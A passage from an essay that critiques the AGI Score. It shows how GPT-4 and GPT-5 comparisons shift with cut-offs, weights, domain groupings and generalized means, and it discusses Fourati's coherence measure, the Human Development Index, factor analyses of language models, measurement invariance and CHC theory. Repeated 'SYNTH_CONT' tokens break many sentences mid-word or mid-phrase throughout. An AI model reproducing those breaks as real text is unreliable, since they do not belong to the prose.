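| 50 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | Very substantial progress |
| 70 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent | Interesting progress |
| 90 percent | 0 percent | 30 percent | Interesting progress |
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 20 percent | None |

The same test results can support any of the three claims about GPT-5, or none. Raising the cut-off from 40 to 41 percent lowers its coverage from 80 to 50 percent, because it scores exactly 40 percent in three domains.

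The cut-offs in the top and bottom rows are hard to defend. Few people would call a system competent in a domain where it got 30 percent of the points, and many graduates would fail to get 100 percent. Cut-offs of 50 and 90 percent are both reasonable, but they lead to different claims. A developer who had already seen the results could choose whichever of the two made its system look better.

An average avoids this problem at the level of domains because it reflects how far a result is from the cut-off. The AGI Score still has cut-offs within domains, as pass marks for particular abilities.

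### Changing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 percent of the total. People who build economic and social indices have argued for decades about how to weight components. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission, describes all weights, including equal ones, as essentially value judgments. Equal weighting can also hide a lack of evidence about which components matter.

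Suppose each domain can have a weight of anywhere from 5 to 20 percent. GPT-5 does best if its three strongest domains get 20 percent each, reasoning gets 10, and the other six get 5 each:

0.20 × (100 + 100 + 90) + 0.10 × 70 + 0.05 × (60 + 40 + 40 + 40 + 30 + 0) = 75.5

The model's average is lowest, at 41 percent, if the heaviest weights go to memory storage, speed and two of the domains where it scores 40 percent.

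GPT-4's average ranges from 13.5 to 42.5 under the same limits. The two ranges overlap slightly, so someone using different weights for each model could put GPT-4 ahead. With the same weights for both, GPT-5 leads by between 15.5 and 45.5 points.

There are ordinary reasons to use unequal weights, though only someone who wanted a particular answer would choose the most extreme ones. A law firm that wants summaries of documents should give reading a lot of weight and hearing almost none, while a company that wants a system to answer its phones should weight hearing heavily.

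Leaving out a domain altogether has a smaller effect. Without memory storage, GPT-5's average is 63, and without mathematics it's 52.

### Regrouping the abilities

Drawing the boundaries between domains differently can also change the weights. Memory storage and memory retrieval are separate domains in the AGI Score, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total. Older versions of CHC theory treated them as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20 percent in the combined domain and averaged 61 percent over nine domains.

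Someone else might merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, on the grounds that all three mostly reflect what people learn at school. GPT-5 would then have one very good result instead of three, and its average over eight domains would be 47.

A third option is to ignore the domains and give all 47 narrower abilities the same weight. GPT-5 would get 54 percent and GPT-4 would still get 27. But speed, which has ten abilities, would make up 21 percent of the total, while memory retrieval, which has two, would make up only 4 percent.

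The OECD handbook warns about a related problem, double counting. If two indicators mostly measure the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both. One remedy is to reduce the weights of strongly correlated indicators, but a high correlation doesn't prove that two indicators are redundant. Across countries, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, yet a researcher might have good reason to count both. So choosing the groups requires a theory of what the index is meant to measure, which statistics alone can't supply.

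The handbook recommends trying the alternatives and reporting how much the results change. It does this for an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, using five weighting methods. Finland came first or joint first every time, but Norway's rank ranged from 5th to 16th. Any one of the five rankings alone would not show that Norway's rank depended much more on the weighting than Finland's did.

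### How much can one ability make up for another?

Adding up points, or taking their arithmetic mean, allows full compensation: a system can make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere. The generalized mean is a family of averages that allow different amounts of compensation. For results *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how heavily the average penalizes unevenness. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

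Suppose an even system gets 50 in each of two domains, while an uneven system gets 90 in one and 10 in the other.

| Exponent | Name | Even system | Uneven system | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | Full: a point is worth the same everywhere |
| 0.5 | No common name | 50 | 40 | Slightly limited |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50 | 30 | Partial: doubling one result makes up for halving another |
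| −1 | Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 | Weak |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 50 | 10 | None |

The geometric mean multiplies scores together, so a single zero makes it zero, however good the system's other scores are. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each have at least one zero, so both get 0 under the geometric mean and under the minimum.

The arithmetic mean assumes what economists call preference independence, which means that the trade-off between two components doesn't depend on the others. In the AGI Score, an extra point for mathematics would have to be worth as much in a system that forgets everything overnight as in one that doesn't. This is hard to believe if abilities depend on one another, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the ones they measure do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components. Taken literally, that analogy would mean scoring a system by its lowest component,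 which would give GPT-5 a zero.

But abilities can compensate for one another to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds such as very long prompts and external search "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long prompts take a lot of computing power, and they fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, as managing a six-month project does. But they work for many shorter tasks, and some tasks, such as translating a single letter, can be done without long-term memory. The right amount of compensation depends on the task, so there may be no exponent that suits every use of the score.

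### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its average

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. If *L*, *S* and *Y* are the three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the two formulas in Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, are

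old HDI = (*L* + *S* + *Y*) / 3

new HDI = (*L* × *S* × *Y*)^(1/3)

*Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a UNDP research paper by Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), had proposed this change. The old formula treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes. A defense of the change in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* explains that, under the new formula, the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement.

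This apparent improvement had a side effect. In a poor country with a life expectancy component of 0.5 and an income component of 0.1, adding 0.01 to either had the same effect under the old formula. Under the new one, adding 0.01 raises the income factor by 10 percent but the life expectancy factor by only 2 percent, so a gain in the income component counts about five times as much as an equal gain in the life expectancy component.

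Martin Ravallion, a World Bank economist, objected to this in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He argued that the new index had greatly reduced its implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users wouldn't realize it. A defender of the HDI replied that it was incorrect even to calculate such trade-offs. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion found this puzzling, because the same defender had criticized the old index for its constant trade-offs. Ravallion seems to be right, since anyone who changes an average to get better trade-offs has to be willing to look at the new ones.

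According to a later article, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Ravallion's preferred alternative to the HDI has more sensible trade-offs but produces less sensible rankings of countries.

A geometric AGI Score would have similar side effects. If a model scored 10 percent in memory storage and 90 percent in general knowledge, raising storage to 20 percent would double that factor, while raising knowledge to 100 percent would increase that factor by only 11 percent. Storage may deserve that much extra credit, but choosing the geometric mean provides no evidence that it does.

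### The coherence-based measure

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati argues that an arithmetic mean overstates progress because general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. Instead of choosing a single exponent, he averages over a range of them:

1. Express each domain result as a number from 0 to 1.
2. Replace any zero with a floor of 0.000001, so that the calculation doesn't break down.
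3. Calculate the generalized mean for exponents from −1 to 1.
4. Plot the means as a curve and divide the area under it by 2, the width of the range. The result is the average height of the curve.

He reports these results, in percent:

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

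Fourati used GPT-5's older total of 58. The profile that totals 57 has a geometric mean of 15 and an average of 23 over the range.

He averages over a range of exponents because each single exponent has a drawback. The arithmetic mean gives uneven systems too high a score. The minimum reflects progress only in the weakest domain, and the harmonic mean has nearly the same problem. He regards the geometric mean, which has exponent 0, as a good compromise and chose a range with 0 in the middle.

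### Testing the measure's own choices

GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because its memory storage score is 0. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces that zero with a floor of 0.0001 percent. He describes the floor as small enough not to affect the results, but it does affect them when a model has a zero. This table shows how GPT-5's scores change when memory storage is given other values.

| Value for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence-based measure |
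|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with no floor | 57 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.0001 percent | 57 | 15 | 23 |
| 1 percent | 57 | 39 | 36 |
| 10 percent (one point) | 58 | 49 | 48 |

The last row is the most worrying. If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage, its AGI Score would have risen only from 57 to 58, but its coherence-based score would have more than doubled, rising by 25 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati presents a similar example, in which a future model raises its memory storage from 0 to 30 percent, as evidence that fixing a weakness can greatly improve a system. That may be right, but GPT-5's zero depends partly on a rule against external memory tools, and a measure shouldn't change so much because of one grader's decision about one point.

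The score also depends on the range of exponents. GPT-5 gets 45 percent with a range from 0 to 1 and about 16 percent with a range from −2 to 1. Its generalized mean is below 1 percent for every exponent of −0.2 or lower, so extending the range downward mostly adds near-zero values to the average. GPT-4 gets 14 percent with the narrower range and 5 percent with the wider one, so GPT-5 scores about three times as high as GPT-4 with either range.

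Fourati also applies geometric means within the domains. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 percent to 19 percent because it scored zero on adaptation, and its hearing score falls from 60 percent to about 1 percent. He concludes that even 24 percent should count as an upper bound. But many of these zeros mean only that the model missed a pass mark, and a geometric mean treats a near miss as a complete lack of ability.

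As further support, Fourati compares his scores with results on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 got about 18 and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to his 24 percent for the model than to 58 percent. GPT-4 got 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, which is close to his 7 percent.

This is weak evidence, because someone could find a benchmark to match almost any score. Fourati's appendix lists results for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, on 17 benchmarks. They range from 1 percent on a very hard mathematics contest to 94 percent on an easier one. Two of the results, 51 and 62 percent, would support the arithmetic mean equally well.

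The same appendix applies his method to these benchmarks, where a low result may reflect a hard test rather than the lack of an essential ability. The harmonic mean of GPT-5.1's 17 results is 11 percent, but it rises to 28 percent without the very hard mathematics contest. Adding one sufficiently hard exam can therefore make the same model look much less coherent.

Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, and he recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside his measure. He also writes that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability can't be described as having achieved a given fraction of AGI. By that standard, GPT-5 can't be described as either 24 percent or 57 percent of the way to AGI.

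### A score of 90 percent with no lasting memory

Because the AGI Score is a sum, a system could reach 90 percent with full marks in nine domains and 0 for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, and say that a form of "amnesia" would leave such a system functionally impaired. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the score.

If someone applied the 2012 rule to the ten domains, this amnesiac system would cover nine of them, and its developers could claim to have almost reached AGI. Its coherence-based score would be 38 percent, the same as a system that scored 38 percent in every domain. Neither result seems right, because the amnesiac system could do brilliant mathematics and writing within a single conversation, far beyond what the mediocre system could do, but nobody could teach it a job.

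Defenders of the 2012 rule can reasonably reply that it would probably exclude a system that stored nothing new. The rule's list has separate areas for memory and learning, and such a system would struggle in both. Failing both would leave it with 12 of 14 areas, or 86 percent, which is below the cut-off. The scenarios would also help exclude it, since a virtual student who forgot each lesson by the next morning could hardly get through high school. The reply is weaker if a scorer gives credit for memory because the system recalls old facts well, or for learning because it picks things up within a single session.

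They could also say that "almost there" describes how much is missing rather than how useful the system already is. A car without wheels is nearly finished, even though it can't go anywhere. But this argument works only if the missing part is easy to add, and the percentage doesn't measure how easy that is.

Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that only 100 percent signifies AGI on their scale, so they never have to call the amnesiac system an AGI. This is an important point in their favor, because every average discussed here gives 100 to a system with full marks in all ten domains, and the choice of average affects only partial scores. However, partial scores are all that anyone has published, and Hendrycks and colleagues used two of them in their summary to "concretely quantify" progress and the remaining gap. Their warning that the total could be misleading comes much later, in the limitations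 section.

### Why GPT-5 isn't "twice as close"

Taking the points at face value, the gap to AGI shrank from 73 points for GPT-4 to 43 for GPT-5, a reduction of 41 percent. That is less than half, so even on this reading GPT-5 is not twice as close to AGI, although it has 2.1 times as many points.

A bigger problem is that the points have no common unit. A driver can be twice as close to a city because every kilometer is the same length. The AGI Score gives one point for reading quickly, one for adapting to an unstated rule, and one for judging music, but nothing makes these equal amounts of intelligence.

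Converting different measures to a scale from 0 to 1 makes it possible to combine them, but what a step of 0.01 means still depends on the minimum and maximum that somebody chose for each measure. UNDP, for example, converts years of life and dollars of income this way, using minimums and maximums that its *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) describe as "natural zeros" and "aspirational targets".

The scale within each domain is also partly a convention. If the second half of each domain is much harder than the first, a researcher might square every result, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 while 0 and 1 stay the same. GPT-4's average would then be 14.5 percent and GPT-5's 42.3 percent, which is 2.9 times as high. If the first half is harder, the researcher might take square roots instead, which would give averages of 39.3 and 70.1 percent, a ratio of 1.8. Both versions keep the results in each domain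 in the same order, and nobody has the evidence to say which is more accurate.

Rescaling scores can reverse a ranking. A system that scores 60 percent in each of two domains averages 60 percent, while one that scores 100 and 10 percent averages 55. If each score is squared as a proportion before averaging, the second system leads by 50.5 percent to 36.

### What holds under every choice

GPT-5 tied with GPT-4 in three of the ten domains and did better in the other seven, so an average with the same weights for both models can't put GPT-4 ahead, whatever the exponent. Neither can a coverage score with the same cut-offs for both, or rescaling a domain, as long as a better result still gets a higher number. GPT-5 also matched or beat GPT-4 on each of the 47 narrower abilities, so regrouping them can't reverse the order.

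GPT-5 also scored below full marks in eight domains, so any average that gives every domain some weight will be below 100 percent.

Comparisons of this kind are reliable, but they often don't produce a winner. In Fourati's list of 17 benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, beat GPT-5.1 on 16. On the other, a programming test, it scored 76.2 percent to GPT-5.1's 76.3. Someone could still put GPT-5.1 ahead by giving nearly all the weight to that test, but they would have trouble justifying it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, is a more typical case. It did better than GPT-5.1 on the programming test and a test of using tools but worse on most of the others, so a buyer would have to decide which tasks mattered before saying which model was better.

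## Do categories of human ability apply to AI systems?

Every way of averaging GPT-5's results relies on the same ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues took them from CHC theory, arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. But psychologists built CHC theory from differences between people, and the abilities of AI systems may not fall into the same categories.

### Why short tests work for people

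A psychologist can learn a lot about someone from an hour of testing because human abilities are correlated. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two tests of mental ability at about 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, a person at the 84th percentile on one test will typically be at about the 69th percentile on another. The psychologist can therefore use a few tests to estimate how someone would do on many others.

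Abilities that correlate in humans may not correlate in machines. In a 2011 discussion of Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, a participant claimed that testing intelligence was a solved problem. Goertzel replied that psychologists had solved it only for certain forms of human intelligence. He pointed to programs that solved verbal analogies, such as "lawyer is to client as doctor is to whom?", reasonably well but could do nothing else useful.

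Developers can also improve one ability of a modern language model without improving the rest. In *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems human tests, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) give the example of extra training on legal questions. MMLU, a popular collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so this training could raise a model's average score even if the model got substantially worse at chemistry. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say the model's general intelligence had increased.

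### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can check whether abilities correlate among machines by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Ilić and Gignac did this with results they downloaded in March 2024. They started with 3,862 models, but many were slight variations on one another, so they kept only the 591 most distinct. They chose 12 tests, three for each of four CHC abilities: reasoning about new problems, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. If the human categories applied, the tests within each group should have clustered together.

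All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, which is much higher than in people. But the four-factor model failed because it produced negative variances for two factors, which are impossible and usually mean that a model doesn't fit the data. After some exploration, Ilić and Gignac settled on one general factor for all 12 tests and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading, with no separate factor for mathematics or reasoning.

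Later studies also found one dominant factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger and more complete set of results.

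| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variation due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one for knowledge and reading | 66 percent |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One | 90 percent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One | 75 percent |

In people, the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in cognitive test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two other papers on this subject. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many capabilities rise with the computing power used in training, and Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for a hierarchy of hidden capabilities.

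These results make it harder to treat the AGI Score's domains as separate abilities in machines. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are worth 30 points in total, and among the 591 models, those that did well on tests of one mostly did well on tests of the others. People show a similar pattern, though. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which knowledge and reading had a correlation of 0.91.

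The choice of tests also made the human categories harder to detect. Two of the three reasoning tests involved mathematics, and two of the three reading tests were history exams. None of the 12 tests covered vision, short-term memory or speed, because the database had no such tests. A wider selection might have revealed more factors. The study of 37 benchmarks that found some abilities uncorrelated suggests this, as do Krakauer's data, in which programming and a harder version of MMLU had a correlation of only 0.04, though few models had taken both.

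### What the general factor might be

A strong general factor could mean that models have something like general intelligence, but there are simpler explanations.

Scale may explain part of the general factor, since larger models with more training tend to do better at everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Size accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the general factor. The amount of training text would probably explain more, but they had no data on it for most of the models. Sühr and colleagues note that a new benchmark may correlate with older ones only because all of them track training compute. If the older benchmarks didn't measure intelligence, a correlation with them would count against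 the new one.

Another possible explanation is time. Most models released in 2025 are better at everything than most models released in 2020, which would create correlations even between unrelated abilities. Krakauer tested this by predicting each model's scores from its release date and analyzing only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Release date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variation on each benchmark. The main factor still accounted for 77 percent of the remaining variation, so time isn't the whole explanation. But this correction doesn't account for scale, because a rich company and a poor one can release models on the same day.

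Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers will look at. A company that works hard on all the popular benchmarks will make the scores on them correlate. Psychologists don't have this problem to the same degree, since nobody designs people to do well on a particular set of tests.

The correlations are stronger in models than in people partly because the tests are more reliable. A model doesn't get tired, so researchers can give it thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance on the total score. Among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73, but that is still higher than in people.

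Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80 percent among seven models from the following months. Among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64 percent. Models may be starting to specialize, but Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm this.

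His other evidence of specialization is weaker than it looks. After subtracting the general factor from five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. It may still be informative that some benchmarks remained positively correlated, including two tests of difficult reasoning, and a test of school arithmetic with a test of programming.

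### A factor across models isn't a part of any model

Even an undisputed general factor would describe how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. If three companies each sold a translation program and an arithmetic program in a single bundle, and the companies with more money bought better versions of both, translation and arithmetic scores would tend to rise together across the bundles even though the two programs are separate.

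| Company | Translation score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 30 |
| Medium | 60 | 55 |
| Large | 80 | 80 |

The two scores have a correlation of 1, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet the programs in each bundle share no code. If the large company deleted its arithmetic program, its translation program would work just as well as before. The factor is the size of a company's budget, which isn't part of any bundle.

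Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a pattern in test results, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that causes the pattern. Someone can accept that the pattern exists without accepting that a single capacity causes it. One other explanation is that each test draws on many small processes, and any two tests share some of them. Another is that abilities help one another develop, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

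Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so it will also miss anything they all have in common. If every model scores zero on memory storage, memory will never appear as a factor, although it may be the most important thing the models lack. Hendrycks and colleagues found the zeros for GPT-4 and GPT-5 because they started from a list of human abilities, which is a good reason to use one.

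The share of variation that a factor explains also doesn't show how close the models are to AGI. Ilić and Gignac write that general intelligence in people exists at every level of ability, so on this view, a population of very weak models could have a perfect general factor. Krakauer converts the factor into a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the weakest of his 19 models and 100 is the strongest. GPT-4 gets 58 on this scale, but its score would fall if he added a much better model. The 58 therefore can't be compared with GPT-4's AGI Score of 27, which is on a scale whose endpoint is supposed to be fixed.

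### Does the same score mean the same ability?

To compare a model with a person, a researcher needs measurement invariance. A test has this property if people and models with the same level of the ability have the same chance of getting each score. Sühr and colleagues express it as

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

where *X* is the test result, *ξ* is the ability, *g* is the group (here, people or models) and *F* is the distribution of results. Once the ability is known, learning which group the test-taker belongs to should make no difference.

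A simple model of a test shows how this can go wrong:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *α* is the score of someone with no ability, *λ* is the loading, which is the increase in score per unit of ability, and *ε* is chance. Suppose that on a set of pattern puzzles *λ* is 1 for everyone, but *α* is 10 for people and 30 for models, because the models were trained on many discussions of similar puzzles. A score of about 60 then indicates an ability of 50 in a person but only 30 in a model. If *λ* also differs, the gap between the scores of people and models of equal ability will vary with ability, so subtracting a constant will not correct for it.

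Nobody can observe *ξ* directly, so researchers estimate the loadings from a large sample in each group and compare them. Sühr and colleagues did this with one statement from a personality test, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people it had a loading of 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation in their answers. When they gave GPT-4 the whole test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only 6 percent, and the statement was only slightly more closely related to open-mindedness than to neuroticism. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had also found substantially different loadings. *Position* adds that *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tests of sexism, racism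 and morality, whose results did not match how the models behaved in other tasks.

This is good evidence against giving personality tests to chatbots, but weaker evidence about tests of ability. A personality test has no correct answers, and a model can give flattering ones, but it can't solve calculus problems that way. The sample is also odd, because Sühr and colleagues treated 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people, and they had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. Ilić and Gignac instead treated each model as an individual, which raises the question of what a representative sample of models would be.

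For ability tests, the nearest evidence comes from attempts to try out exam questions on language models instead of students. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of the 1,031 questions in a Brazilian national exam. Simulated students also tend to be too alike, and nearly all of them answer the easy questions correctly. This suggests that a question can measure differences among students well but differences among models poorly. But a model that imitates a struggling student badly might still have the ability that the exam measures.

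Invariance can fail even when the test-takers are all language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same questions in English and other languages, and looked for questions whose difficulty shifted relative to the rest of the test. An average of 48 percent of questions shifted on a set of mathematics problems in ten other languages, and 32 percent shifted on MMLU. The average shift across both tests was equivalent to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The AGI Score's examples are all in English, so a grader who translated them could get a different result for reasons other than the model's ability in the domain.

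No one appears to have published a test of invariance between people and models on the AGI Score's own tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they investigate whether AI systems have the underlying narrow abilities that people have, and that claim requires invariance. They graded only two models, too few to estimate the factor loadings that such a test would compare.

The problem affects some of the 100 points more than others. A grader can test whether a system transcribes speech by giving it speech to transcribe, and it hardly matters whether the system draws on the same hidden ability as people do. Invariance matters when a task is used as evidence of a broader ability. Completing grids of shapes and sorting cards by an unstated rule have little use in themselves, but they earn points because, in people, they are related to reasoning in general. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception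 and Measurement* (2026) defends the use of psychology's methods on the grounds that researchers can study what models do without settling whether they truly understand. That is a sound defense of the transcription test, but it doesn't establish that a model that does well on the grids can do other kinds of reasoning.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) gives a reason to be careful about applying categories of human ability to AI systems. It compared three ways of estimating how people and models organize a set of concepts: listing each thing's features, rating how similar two things are, and picking the more similar pair out of three things. People's answers were consistent across the three methods, and the models' answers weren't. The models are old now, but researchers could repeat the check on new ones. If three tests of supposedly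 the same ability give conflicting results for a model, at least two of them are measuring something else.

### The dispute over CHC theory

Psychologists also disagree about whether CHC theory correctly describes people. The theory combines the work of Carroll, who placed a general factor at the top, with that of Horn, who didn't believe in one. Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) criticize this combination in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*. They argue that intelligence tests measure the general factor much better than they measure many of the broad abilities, so a person's separate scores often add little reliable information to the overall score.

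Kevin McGrew, who did much to combine the two accounts and is a co-author of the AGI Score, by contrast defends the use of scores for broad abilities. He regards CHC theory as a framework that researchers should keep revising. In some recent work, he and his colleagues have modeled these abilities as a network that has no general factor and in which the abilities directly influence one another.

Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to Canivez and Youngstrom for the limitations of CHC theory. In its favor, they mention that almost all major clinical intelligence tests since around 2000 have followed CHC designs. This shows the theory is influential, but it's only partly independent evidence for the theory, since researchers are more likely to find abilities with a test built to measure them.

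The dispute has limited bearing on AI. If Canivez and Youngstrom are right, a person's ten scores mostly measure the same thing, but GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 100 percent, so they clearly don't. Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory mainly as a checklist, which can be useful even if its items don't correspond to separate parts of the mind.

CHC theory does not dictate the AGI Score's list of domains. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 broad abilities in the latest version of the theory, while the AGI Score has ten domains. Leaving out touch and movement and giving each remaining domain ten points were both decisions about what AGI should mean, and factor analysis supports neither.

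### Capability contortions

A machine can also do well on a task by using one ability in place of another, as in the two "capability contortions" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The first method uses a long prompt in place of lasting memory, so the amount the model has to read grows quickly. If a project produces 10,000 words of notes a day and the model rereads all of them once a day, it will have read 50.5 million words after 100 days. An assistant who read each note once and remembered it would have read one million. If a prompt can hold at most 500,000 words, the method stops working after day 50.

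The second workaround uses search in place of recall. Software looks up passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this hides the model's inability to reliably retrieve what it learned in training and its lack of a memory of its own experiences that it can update. Search over private documents helps with the lack of memory, but they argue that looking up facts isn't a substitute for learning from experience. They worry that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

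The opposite view is that only results should count. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of a 2023 Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, told Scientific American that she and her co-authors deliberately focused on what an AI can do, not how it does it. She considers the "how" an important but separate scientific question. People use workarounds too. A pharmacist who checks every dose in a handbook is safer than one who relies on memory, and nobody would call that pharmacist's competence an illusion. Krakauer goes further and treats tool use as a new dimension of capability for AI systems, not as a way to hide a missing one.

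Both views are reasonable because they apply to different questions. A firm that wants to know whether a system can answer customers' questions about its products should test it with search switched on, because that is how the system will work. If the firm wants to infer that the system could also take over as shop manager, it matters how the system produces its answers. People who can recall last month's conversations have usually learned from them as well, but a system with search can retrieve those conversations without having learned from them, so its recall doesn't support the same inference.

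For example, a manager might come to distrust a supplier after 30 slightly late deliveries, each too minor to mention at the time. No single search would find that pattern unless somebody already suspected it. A grader could scatter records of the deliveries among several thousand messages and ask the system which supplier to drop. If the system failed, Hendrycks and colleagues would be right that search had been hiding a weakness. If it did as well as experienced managers on many such tests, at a reasonable cost, it would be hard to say what ability it still lacked.

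The AGI Score can't reflect the second outcome because its memory tests prohibit external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real memory system might be a module that continually adjusts the model's internal settings. Such a module could earn all ten points for memory storage, while an external database that gave the same answers would earn none. Banning external tools helps researchers who want to know how a model works, but it makes the score a worse guide to what people can do with the model.

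## Would a profile compared with human results serve better than one number?

Hendrycks and colleagues advise reading the AGI Score together with the ten domain results, but Burnell and colleagues don't use a single score. Under their framework, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, a grader reports how a system compares with a sample of adults on each of ten kinds of ability.

A month earlier, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had described the problem of "jagged intelligence". According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), a DeepMind model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models still got elementary questions wrong. Hassabis thought developers would have to fix this unevenness before reaching AGI.

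### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues call the ten abilities faculties. Eight are basic, and the last two in this table are composites of several others.

| Faculty | What it covers | Why a general system needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | To observe its surroundings and respond to them |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | To communicate and to carry out tasks |
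| Attention | Focusing on what matters | To cope with a complex environment on limited resources |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | To adapt to new situations |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | To keep what it has learned |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | To make inferences when facts are uncertain |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring its own thinking | To notice errors and change strategy |
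| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition, flexibility | To pursue a goal |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields | To apply several faculties to one obstacle |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information | To deal with people and other systems |

The list of abilities in DeepMind's framework draws on brain imaging, experiments and studies of patients as well as psychological tests. This is an advantage over CHC theory, because studying patients who have lost an ability can reveal that ability even if it varies too little among healthy people to appear as a factor. The framework gives separate results for attention, metacognition and social cognition, none of which is a domain in the AGI Score.

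The faculties overlap. Planning is an executive function, for example, but problem solving also depends on it, so a system that plans badly will probably do poorly on both.

### From tasks to a profile

The protocol has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** The grader gives it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private to prevent contamination. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
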